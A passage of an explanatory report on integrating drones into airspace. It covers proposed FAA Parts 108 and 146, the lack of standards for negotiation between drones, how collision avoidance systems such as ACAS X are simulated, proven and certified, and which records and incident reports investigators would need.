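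Part 108 would require drones to broadcast Remote ID, but pilots could not rely on that signal to avoid them. The FAA designed Remote ID to let police and others identify a drone. In research GAO describes, some beacons reached far enough for a pilot to avoid the drone, but others that met the FAA's standard reached only a fraction of that distance.

### Two drones in the same place

Part 108 relies mainly on planning to keep drones apart. TTP reports that operators would have to use strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring in controlled airspace and over the three most densely populated of the FAA's five categories of land. Conformance monitoring checks whether each drone keeps to its plan. Outside controlled airspace, operators could fly over the other two categories without either.

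The reasoning is that collision risk varies widely with traffic density. According to TTP, the proposal cites research by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which estimated the risk in uncontrolled airspace without any protection at about one collision per 10,000 flight hours in dense traffic and one per million in sparse traffic. An operator that kept 100 drones in the air for ten hours a day would fly 365,000 hours a year, and would have about 36 collisions a year at the higher rate or about one every three years at the lower rate. Those figures support lighter rules for sparse traffic, provided that someone notices when the traffic is no longer sparse.

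The proposal is least complete on conflicts in the air that planning cannot settle. Some higher-risk operations would need drones that can detect and avoid other drones, but TTP notes that the standards for doing so remain unresolved. ACAS sXu supplies an algorithm, and in 2023 the FAA asked for comments on combining it with some form of communication between drones and on whether the FAA should prescribe the method. Choosing a good manoeuvre for one drone is not enough if the other drone's software cannot receive the first drone's message.

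Larger autonomous aircraft would mostly remain outside Part 108. A Cessna Caravan, for example, is far too heavy for it. The general right-of-way rule that applies to such aircraft relies on a pilot who can see other traffic, and Reliable Robotics wants the FAA to amend it to accept approved electronic detection instead. The company told AIN that it could certify and operate its aircraft through special conditions or waivers, but a general rule would be simpler.

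### Certifying the ground services

A company that provides traffic management to drone operators now needs a letter of acceptance from the FAA, tied to specific waivers or exemptions. The proposed Part 146 would replace these letters with certification. The FAA would class these companies, called automated data service providers, as air agencies, a group that includes flight schools, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Their services could include strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring. An operator could also provide these services for its own flights if it met the same requirements.

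The FAA would require the services to follow industry standards after testing them. ASTM F3548, which the North Texas network already uses, is an obvious candidate. If the FAA accepted it for this purpose, following this voluntary standard would become a normal way to comply with a binding rule, although companies could propose another way.

Butterworth-Hayes, in *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, quotes Amit Ganjoo of ANRA calling Part 146 the missing regulatory link for traffic management. ANRA sells traffic management services and would benefit from a recognised certificate, but the legal point is sound, because an acceptance letter attached to one operator's waiver is a poor basis for a network that many companies share. The Northern Plains UAS Test Site, which tests drones in North Dakota, expects the same infrastructure to support crewed flights eventually.

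Pilots' groups want stronger supervision of the providers, including audits and a clear ban on conflicts of interest, according to AOPA's *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule*. For example, a delivery company could run the service that plans both its own flights and a rival's, and file its own plans first. Because the first plan filed normally keeps its place, delaying the rival's plan by a second or two could determine which company flew on time. An auditor would need the services' time-stamped logs to detect such a delay.

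An investigator could answer only part of such a question from the records listed in the FAA's fact sheet. Providers would keep their test data and a history of software revisions. Operators would keep each flight's path, altitudes and times, and would report losses of control and failures of a data service. The fact sheet does not mention messages between drones, so the investigator could establish that one drone turned towards another but perhaps not whether the two had agreed on the turn.

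Certification would not connect the services to controllers either. General Aviation News (2025) reports that the Experimental Aircraft Association, a group for private pilots and aircraft builders, analyzed UTM and concluded that it has "no current compatibility with ATC technology". The association describes UTM as strictly a service between drones, which is fair for the present network, although a controller's system could subscribe to the plans.

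### No plan yet for two-way communication

The FAA's long-term aim is for all airspace users to share their position and some of their intent electronically. In its planning documents, the agency forecasts that the first parts of this system will be working in about 2035. In February 2026, GAO examined how drones would communicate with other aircraft in the system and found that the FAA had not identified specific actions or technical milestones for achieving this.

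The most detailed document GAO describes is a set of roadmaps the FAA updated in May 2025. One shows work on detect and avoid for drones running from 2024 to 2030, but it contains only four milestones, all in 2025 and 2026. These concern performance standards that RTCA and others are preparing for detection equipment and control links. None covers a system that would let a drone and a helicopter exchange messages.

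FAA officials told GAO that they had put their limited resources into the drone rule and waivers. Putting these first was defensible, because operators needed permission to fly before they needed a shared way to communicate. But the rule could greatly increase drone traffic years before the agency knows how drones will communicate with everyone else. If routine flights under Part 108 began in 2027, the first parts of the shared system would be due about eight years later.

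GAO recommended that the FAA set out federal and private roles, estimated costs and technical milestones. The Department of Transportation agreed, and acknowledged that drones and other aircraft need to see and communicate with each other electronically. GAO lists the recommendation as open. The next fixed date is May 2027, when the FAA must produce an integrated plan for the future airspace. Congress requires the plan to identify technology gaps, costs, responsibilities and milestones, so it would be the natural place to address GAO's recommendation.

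### Standards for the radio link

Direct links between aircraft are even less settled. The FAA has worked with industry on "aircraft-to-everything" communication and envisions these links feeding data to ACAS. But FAA officials told GAO that they had no long-term plan for the technology and that industry should determine what it needs. Industry has reason to want a decision, because a manufacturer that chooses a radio on its own may find that no other company's drones can receive its signals.

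IEEE's P1920.2 is the closest thing to a negotiation standard, because it covers the messages that aircraft would exchange when they cross or merge. It is a project, as the "P" indicates, and neither the FAA nor the EU requires aircraft to use it. RTCA and EUROCAE have concentrated on collision avoidance and detection, for which they have published the ACAS Xu standards. EUROCAE is also assessing ACAS sXu for European use.

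3GPP, which writes the technical specifications for mobile phone networks, added aircraft-to-everything services in its Release 18. Drones can use these services to broadcast their identity and exchange detect-and-avoid messages directly. Sabet's experiment used radios from the same family of technology. The specifications cover how drones exchange messages, but they don't include rules for deciding which company's parcel should land first.

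### The cellular test and its waiver

The Department of Transportation is testing whether ordinary mobile networks could help keep aircraft apart. Mondaq describes the Mobile Network Aviation Assessment Program, which will give an app to as many as 2,000 private pilots at a time and fit a purpose-built module to as many as 200 drones. The app and modules will measure the quality of mobile service at different places and heights and send the results to a government database.

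The tests needed special permission because US radio rules bar airborne devices from using some mobile bands. A phone chooses its frequency automatically, so a pilot running the app could break the rules unintentionally. On 11 September 2026 the Federal Communications Commission waived the restriction for test participants until 1 October 2029.

The programme is also considering satellite services that connect directly to a phone, and sidelink, which connects two devices without a mast. Sidelink is the part of the programme closest to negotiation between aircraft. Good mobile coverage alone would not show that aircraft could rely on agreements, because an agreement needs both a proposal and a reply to arrive.

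Other spectrum decisions also reserve no aviation band for radios that drones would use to negotiate with each other. The 450 MHz band that the commission agreed to open in November 2026 is for data links between aircraft and the ground, and heavy drone traffic could overload the transponder frequencies. There is currently no required message format for negotiation radios either.

### What nobody has fixed yet

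The largest gap is the lack of a common vocabulary. Sabet's drones make timed commitments, while the IEEE working group's aircraft request right of way according to priority. If a drone built for one arrangement met a drone built for the other, neither could determine whether the other had agreed to wait, even if both followed their own standards.

A shared format would not settle who assigns priority. Regulators have settled this for crewed aircraft, and the US proposal would settle it for encounters between crewed aircraft and drones. They have not settled it for two drones of equal rank that reach a landing pad at the same time. Regulators would also have to specify how long a commitment binds an aircraft and what may release it early, because otherwise an operator cannot tell whether an agreement was broken or had expired.

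The rules do not require drones or their operators to tell ATC about an agreement when it could affect an airliner or a helicopter, so controllers have no assured source of this information. The "risk message" that the FAA described for North Texas in 2023 would be a modest start, but the fact sheet on Parts 108 and 146 includes no requirement to send one.

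## How could such systems be tested before service and monitored afterwards?

Before a regulator could require aircraft to negotiate, somebody would have to show that negotiation reduced the risk of collision. Flight tests alone cannot show this, because dangerous encounters are too rare. Engineers working on collision avoidance had the same problem. They simulate very large numbers of encounters before a system enters service, and afterwards they collect the advisories it issues in real traffic.

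### Encounters built from radar data

The simulations start from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close together. These models often consist of two Bayesian networks, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey of the field. A Bayesian network records how the value of one quantity changes the probabilities of others. Typically, one network sets the starting heights, speeds and rates of climb, and the other changes them from second to second. If fast climbs are common near airports in the radar data, they will be common in the simulation too.

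Aircraft under ATC need a different encounter model from aircraft whose pilots keep apart by sight. When two airliners converge, a controller turns one of them, so the two paths are related. One widely used model of these "correlated" encounters is based on nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States (*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, 2022). For aircraft under visual flight rules, an "uncorrelated" model generates each path independently and then combines two of them into an encounter.

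The computer runs each encounter with and without the system and counts the near mid-air collisions. Engineers usually count one when two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The comparison gives the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it

Suppose that a million simulated encounters give these results:

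| Near mid-air collisions | Number |
|---|---|
| Without the system | 2,000 |
| With the system, in encounters that also failed without it | 180 |
| With the system, in encounters that were safe without it | 20 |

The risk ratio is 200 ÷ 2,000, or 0.1, so the system removes 90% of the risk. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), which applies the method to pilots looking out for traffic, divides the remaining risk into an unresolved part (here 0.09) and an induced part (0.01). In the induced cases, the manoeuvre created the danger. A few such cases are expected, but a large number could mean that the logic is hazardous in particular conditions.

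Most random encounters are harmless, so engineers simulate more of the dangerous ones and correct for this afterwards. If a certain head-on encounter is 50 times as common in the simulation as in real traffic, they count each one as a fiftieth of an encounter.

Testing on large numbers of encounters also makes it possible to compare two good systems. Suppose 200 near mid-air collisions occur with one system and 160 with another. Chance alone shifts each count by roughly its square root, or 13 to 14, so the gap of 40 could be partly luck. With ten times as many encounters, the counts would be about 2,000 and 1,600, with a chance variation of 40 to 45, and the gap of 400 would be too large to attribute to chance.

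### How good is the evidence for ACAS X?

ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020) reports that ACAS Xa would reduce the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% compared with TCAS II version 7.1, and would produce fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. If TCAS II had a risk ratio of 0.1, the ratio for ACAS Xa would be 0.08.

The comparison between ACAS X and TCAS II is fairly strong because ICAO's figure comes from the same safety simulation that engineers had used to study TCAS II. The figure is weaker as a forecast of performance in service. Designers calculated the ACAS X table from a probabilistic model of the airspace, so testing will not reveal that model's mistakes if the test encounters share them.

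New aircraft make such mistakes more likely. Engineers have built uncorrelated models for small drones, air taxis and air ambulance helicopters, but *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* warns that there may be too little data to model new types accurately. For instance, there are no radar tracks of an air taxi flying commercial routes if it has never flown one. Researchers can partly fill the gap with other data, as in *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019), or with invented situations. In one set of invented test encounters, an aircraft hovers while another flies past, takes off or lands.

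A risk ratio from one setting may not hold in another. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) simulates air taxis that use learned software for tactical separation. For the last layer of protection, it assumes a risk ratio of 0.005 for ACAS X instead of simulating the system, which means that one in 200 collisions would remain.

Suppose this ratio is correct for ordinary traffic. Of 1,000 encounters heading for a collision, 990 are easy and ACAS X fails in one, while the other ten are hard and it fails in four. That gives five failures in 1,000, or 0.005. Now suppose the tactical software resolves all the easy encounters and none of the hard ones. ACAS X still fails in four of the remaining ten, but applying the 0.005 ratio to them gives only 0.05 expected failures, 80 times too few. Engineers have to simulate the layers together to see whether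 they fail in the same encounters.

### What the proofs established

A mathematical proof can cover every encounter that meets its assumptions, whereas a simulation covers only a sample. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes a theorem from earlier work on ACAS X. The researchers defined a region in which an advisory is safe, meaning that the aircraft will not collide even if the system never issues another. They proved that the aircraft will not collide if they start in that region and the system issues only advisories that lie within it, no matter how many new advisories it issues.

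Whether an advisory counts as safe depends on assumptions such as the pilot's reaction time. Suppose that another aircraft is level at the same height and 12 seconds away, and that the system commands a climb. If the pilot reacts after five seconds and climbs as TCAS II assumes, the aircraft gains about 136 feet, enough to avoid a near mid-air collision. If the pilot takes seven seconds to react, the aircraft gains only about 86 feet, which is not enough.

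The safe region can also be used to find errors in the real system, because any entry in the ACAS X table outside it is a possible counterexample. The team that proved the original theorems compared them with a version of the table then under development and found advisories that conflicted with the safety theorem. Such a conflict does not always mean a collision, since ACAS X can strengthen or reverse a command a second later, so the team also worked out safety conditions that allow for later advisories. The comparison gave the designers specific cases to examine, including some that random simulation might never have produced.

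The early proofs also restricted how the other aircraft could move. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which each aircraft makes its own decisions. This is closer to an encounter between two autonomous aircraft, but a proof about manoeuvres does not cover lost messages or broken agreements.

Researchers have applied similar methods to neural networks. They trained one to approximate an ACAS X table so that it would need less memory and run faster. In a version for drones, they used automated solvers to check that the network's alerts were consistent, according to *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). The guidance adds that developers must also show that the mathematical model they verified is valid, since a correct proof about a simplified aircraft may not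 hold for the real one.

### Why two safe systems can fail together

Suppose company A's software withdraws a proposal if no reply arrives within one second, and its own aircraft reply in 0.3 seconds. Company B's software takes 1.2 seconds to reply because it checks more of the surrounding traffic, and its aircraft wait two seconds for an answer. Each fleet works well by itself. But when one of A's aircraft proposes to land before one of B's, it withdraws the proposal and slows down 0.2 seconds before B's aircraft agrees to wait. Both aircraft are then waiting, although each company's software has passed all its tests.

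In a 2020 proposal, ICAO called it essential that a new collision avoidance system does not degrade the performance of others, and that its developers demonstrate this "with a high degree of confidence". The reference is TCAS II version 7.1, so developers know which system theirs must work with.

Even closely related systems differ in ways that a test can miss. Between two TCAS II aircraft, normally only the one with the lower address can start a reversal. An ACAS X unit with the higher address can start one too, as long as no restriction from the other aircraft is in force. A test in which the ACAS X aircraft always had the lower address would miss this difference.

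Autonomous aircraft have no reference system to test against yet, and the number of product combinations grows quickly. Five manufacturers with one product each give 15 pairs, counting pairs of the same product. If each product has three software versions in service, there are 120 pairs and 680 combinations of three aircraft. Testing each product against a common reference would need far fewer trials but would miss problems that the reference does not cover, such as the mismatched waiting times of A and B.

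Interoperability tests would therefore have to combine the companies' actual software and include:

- messages that arrive late, twice, in the wrong order or not at all;
- two aircraft that make competing proposals at the same moment;
- an aircraft that agrees to yield and then cannot;
- a third aircraft, from another manufacturer, in the path of the agreed manoeuvre;
- old and new versions of the same software; and
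- a resolution advisory or a controller's instruction that contradicts the agreement.

Engineers could use existing encounter models to choose how a test encounter begins, but the software under test would have to determine what happens next. An uncorrelated model treats the two aircraft's paths as independent, but negotiating aircraft react to each other. A correlated model includes the effects of controllers' decisions, which negotiation might replace.

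A regulator would also need to define each field before testing. ICAO's proposal reserves two bits in an ADS-B message for uncrewed aircraft and suggests that they could indicate priority, which would allow four levels, numbered 0 to 3. If one company used 0 for the highest priority and another used 3, two aircraft that met might both proceed or both yield.

### Approving software that has learned its behaviour

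Engineers can calculate a risk ratio for learned software as they do for hand-written rules, because the simulation uses only the software's decisions. Learned software is harder to certify. In conventional software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but a trained network has no specific lines for "yield to an aircraft in distress". The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning acknowledges that traditional design assurance is not enough for such systems.

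The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards specific rules. It divides AI in aviation into four levels (EASA, 2026). Level 0 automates information without affecting decisions, Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 acts under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. Two aircraft that reach an agreement before a supervisor can react seem to belong at Level 3.

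EASA's formal proposal of November 2025 covers only Levels 1 and 2, and only software trained on existing data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It leaves reinforcement learning for later, although researchers have used that method to teach simulated drones to keep apart. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A planned second proposal would apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

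In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning. It is guidance for later rulemaking, so developers cannot yet use it to get autonomous negotiation approved under a settled rule. The EU's general AI law does not provide such a rule either, because it leaves most of its requirements for civil aviation to the sector's own legislation (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

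In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires developers to demonstrate safety before use. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that the agency did not predict when it would reach any milestone. According to Airways, the roadmap favours gradual introduction and distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. The distinction matters for negotiation between aircraft because an aircraft that changed its behaviour in service would no longer behave as it did when other manufacturers tested their systems against it.

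*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report published in June 2026, finds that it is still uncertain how to certify such software with confidence. It names collision avoidance as a promising use.

Europe and the United States are relying on a joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body. The two organisations have had a joint committee since 2019. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft.

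| Document | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's formal proposal | Levels 1 and 2; no reinforcement learning | Comments closed; responses pending in September |
| EASA's draft concept paper | Adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning | Guidance; comments closed in August |
| FAA roadmap | Principles for learned and learning AI | Published in 2024, without dates |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Developing and assuring equipment that uses machine learning | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
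| EUROCAE report on reinforcement learning | Gaps in the joint standard | Draft, due June 2027 |

Until these documents are complete, developers could limit what learned software is allowed to decide. The software could propose a manoeuvre, and a simple hand-written program could check the path against nearby traffic and reject anything unsafe. Engineers could verify this checker with established methods. The aircraft could still make poor proposals or refuse good ones, so the arrangement would protect separation better than traffic flow.

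### What advisories in service reveal

The FAA and EUROCONTROL both collect RA reports from Mode S radars. The US figures that Suchy presented came from this kind of monitoring. Each report shows the command, any restriction from the other aircraft, and whether there was more than one threat. If the other aircraft has no Mode S address, the report gives its altitude, distance and bearing instead.

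ACAS X should make monitoring easier. Its reports have a different code from those of TCAS II, so analysts can compare the two systems in the same traffic. It also broadcasts a resolution advisory about once a second, while most older units do so about every eight seconds, so a network of simple receivers could follow changes to the advisory much more closely.

Evidence from service has already led to changes in the equipment. Version 7.1 of TCAS II was introduced because one crew had manoeuvred against their advisory in some cases, and crews had misunderstood "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" in others. A later correction applied to units that track distant aircraft through ADS-B and switch to interrogating them as they come closer. According to ICAO's proposal, jumps in the ADS-B position could remain in the calculation after the switch and cause a false RA. The jumps came from varying processing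 delays in the aircraft's equipment.

A half-second delay can misplace an airliner flying at 450 knots by about 116 metres. If that error appears between two measurements one second apart, the aircraft seems to be flying 225 knots faster or slower than it is. ICAO proposed requiring protection against leftover ADS-B data during the switch, so that manufacturers could keep the quieter tracking method without the false alerts.

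Drafting the ACAS X provisions also exposed an old error in the standard, which required that fewer than one in a million established Mode S tracks be false, meaning that they matched no real aircraft. The panel found that this figure was incorrect for existing systems and proposed one in 1,000 instead. Such errors can remain in a standard for years if nobody compares its requirements with the equipment's actual performance.

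A regulator could not wait for collisions to judge whether the system was safe. If the target were one collision in 10 million flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying eight hours a day would need about ten years without a collision to show with 95% confidence that it met the target. Tracking broken agreements between aircraft would reveal a problem much sooner. If the fleet made 3,000 agreements an hour and normally broke one in 1,000, the regulator would expect about 72 broken agreements a day. A software update that raised the rate by 30% would bring the daily number to about 94, an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

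Such a comparison requires counting all agreements as well as the failures. Otherwise, a rise from 72 to 94 failures could mean only that traffic had grown.

### What a recorder would have to keep

Flight recorder rules already cover some data link messages. In the EU, aeroplanes must record messages exchanged with air traffic services, such as CPDLC clearances, if they received their first certificate of airworthiness on or after 8 April 2014, can use data link and must carry a cockpit voice recorder. The record must include information on the messages' time and priority, and enough detail to match them with records kept on the ground. US rules similarly require aircraft that must carry both a voice recorder and a flight data recorder to record data link messages if their data link equipment was installed on or after 6 December 2010.

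These rules would help an investigator reconstruct an exchange between a crew and a controller, but they suit two delivery drones poorly, because the drones have no cockpit and do not have to carry a voice recorder. The European rule covers the aeroplane's own surveillance broadcasts, such as ADS-B Out, only as far as the system's design makes this practicable, and it does not mention proposals that the software refused.

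To reconstruct a negotiation, an investigator would need at least the following from each aircraft:

| Record | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| Every negotiation message sent and received | What did the aircraft agree, and did both have the same agreement? |
| Messages rejected, with the reason | Did the software discard a genuine message as forged or expired? |
| Time of each event, and the state of the clock | Which came first, the cancellation or the turn? |
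| Software version and settings | Can engineers reproduce the decision? |
| Own position and estimated positions of nearby traffic | Did the software act on wrong data? |
| Chosen action and the actions it ruled out | Was there a safer choice? |
| Instructions from the supervisor or controller | Did a person override the agreement? |

The times in the logs need special care because clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose that aircraft A's log shows it cancelling an agreement at 12:00:05.0, and B's log shows B turning at 12:00:05.3. B seems to have responded to the cancellation. But if B's clock was half a second ahead of A's, B turned at 12:00:04.8 by A's clock and broke the agreement while it was still in force.

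Investigators can correct the clocks if both aircraft record when each message left and arrived. Suppose that A sends a message at 10.00 seconds by its own clock, and B receives it at 10.55 by B's. B replies at 10.75, and A receives the reply at 10.30. If the delay is the same in both directions:

clock difference = [(10.55 − 10.00) + (10.75 − 10.30)] ÷ 2 = 0.5 seconds

B's clock is half a second ahead of A's, and each message took 0.05 seconds to arrive. This calculation is impossible if only A's recorder survives, which is a good reason to include send times in the messages.

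Storage is a smaller problem. A drone in Sabet's lightest traffic would have 157 neighbours. If it received ten 300-byte beacons a second from each, recording them all would take about 1.7 gigabytes an hour, which fits on a cheap memory card. Sending that much to the ground from every drone would be expensive, so drones could transmit the agreements and keep the beacons on board. A forger could try to fill the memory with false messages, but the recorder could save a few examples and only count the rest.

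ICAO's proposal requires a collision avoidance unit to send its software part number to the transponder, which makes the version available along with other Mode S data. A negotiating aircraft could report its software version in the same way. The operator would also have to keep a working copy of every version it had flown, so that investigators could run the trained network as well as identify it.

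### Who should keep the records and report incidents

Operators are the obvious choice to keep the detailed logs, since the data come from their aircraft and they answer to the regulator for separation. But an operator whose drone broke an agreement has a reason to hide or destroy the record. The other aircraft's log provides an independent check only if that aircraft belongs to a different company.

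A regulator or an independent safety body could hold all the logs. This would protect the evidence, but it would also put customers' addresses and companies' traffic in one place, where a single breach could expose them all. A better arrangement would leave the full logs with operators and require them to send a short record of each agreement to an independent body within minutes. The record would contain the terms, the times, the software versions and a digital fingerprint of the full log. If an operator later altered the log, it would no longer match the fingerprint.

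Incident reporting needs a larger change, because it now depends mostly on people noticing that something went wrong. A remote supervisor with three aircraft may not notice that one of them missed a commitment by four seconds. EU law requires crews to report a resolution advisory within 72 hours. US operators must notify accident investigators immediately if a crew flying under instrument rules had to follow such an advisory to avert a substantial risk of collision. EASA's *ED Decision 2026/005/R* (2026) aligned guidance for aircraft designers, manufacturers and maintenance organisations with the EU's reporting law.

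The aircraft's software should therefore create a report automatically when an agreement fails, when collision avoidance activates, or when separation falls below the required distance. The operator would add an explanation, and the independent body would match the report with the other aircraft's. If only one report arrived, the body would need to investigate why the other was missing. Controllers should also be able to file reports, since they may see a drone make an unexplained turn near an airliner when both drones have recorded a successful agreement.
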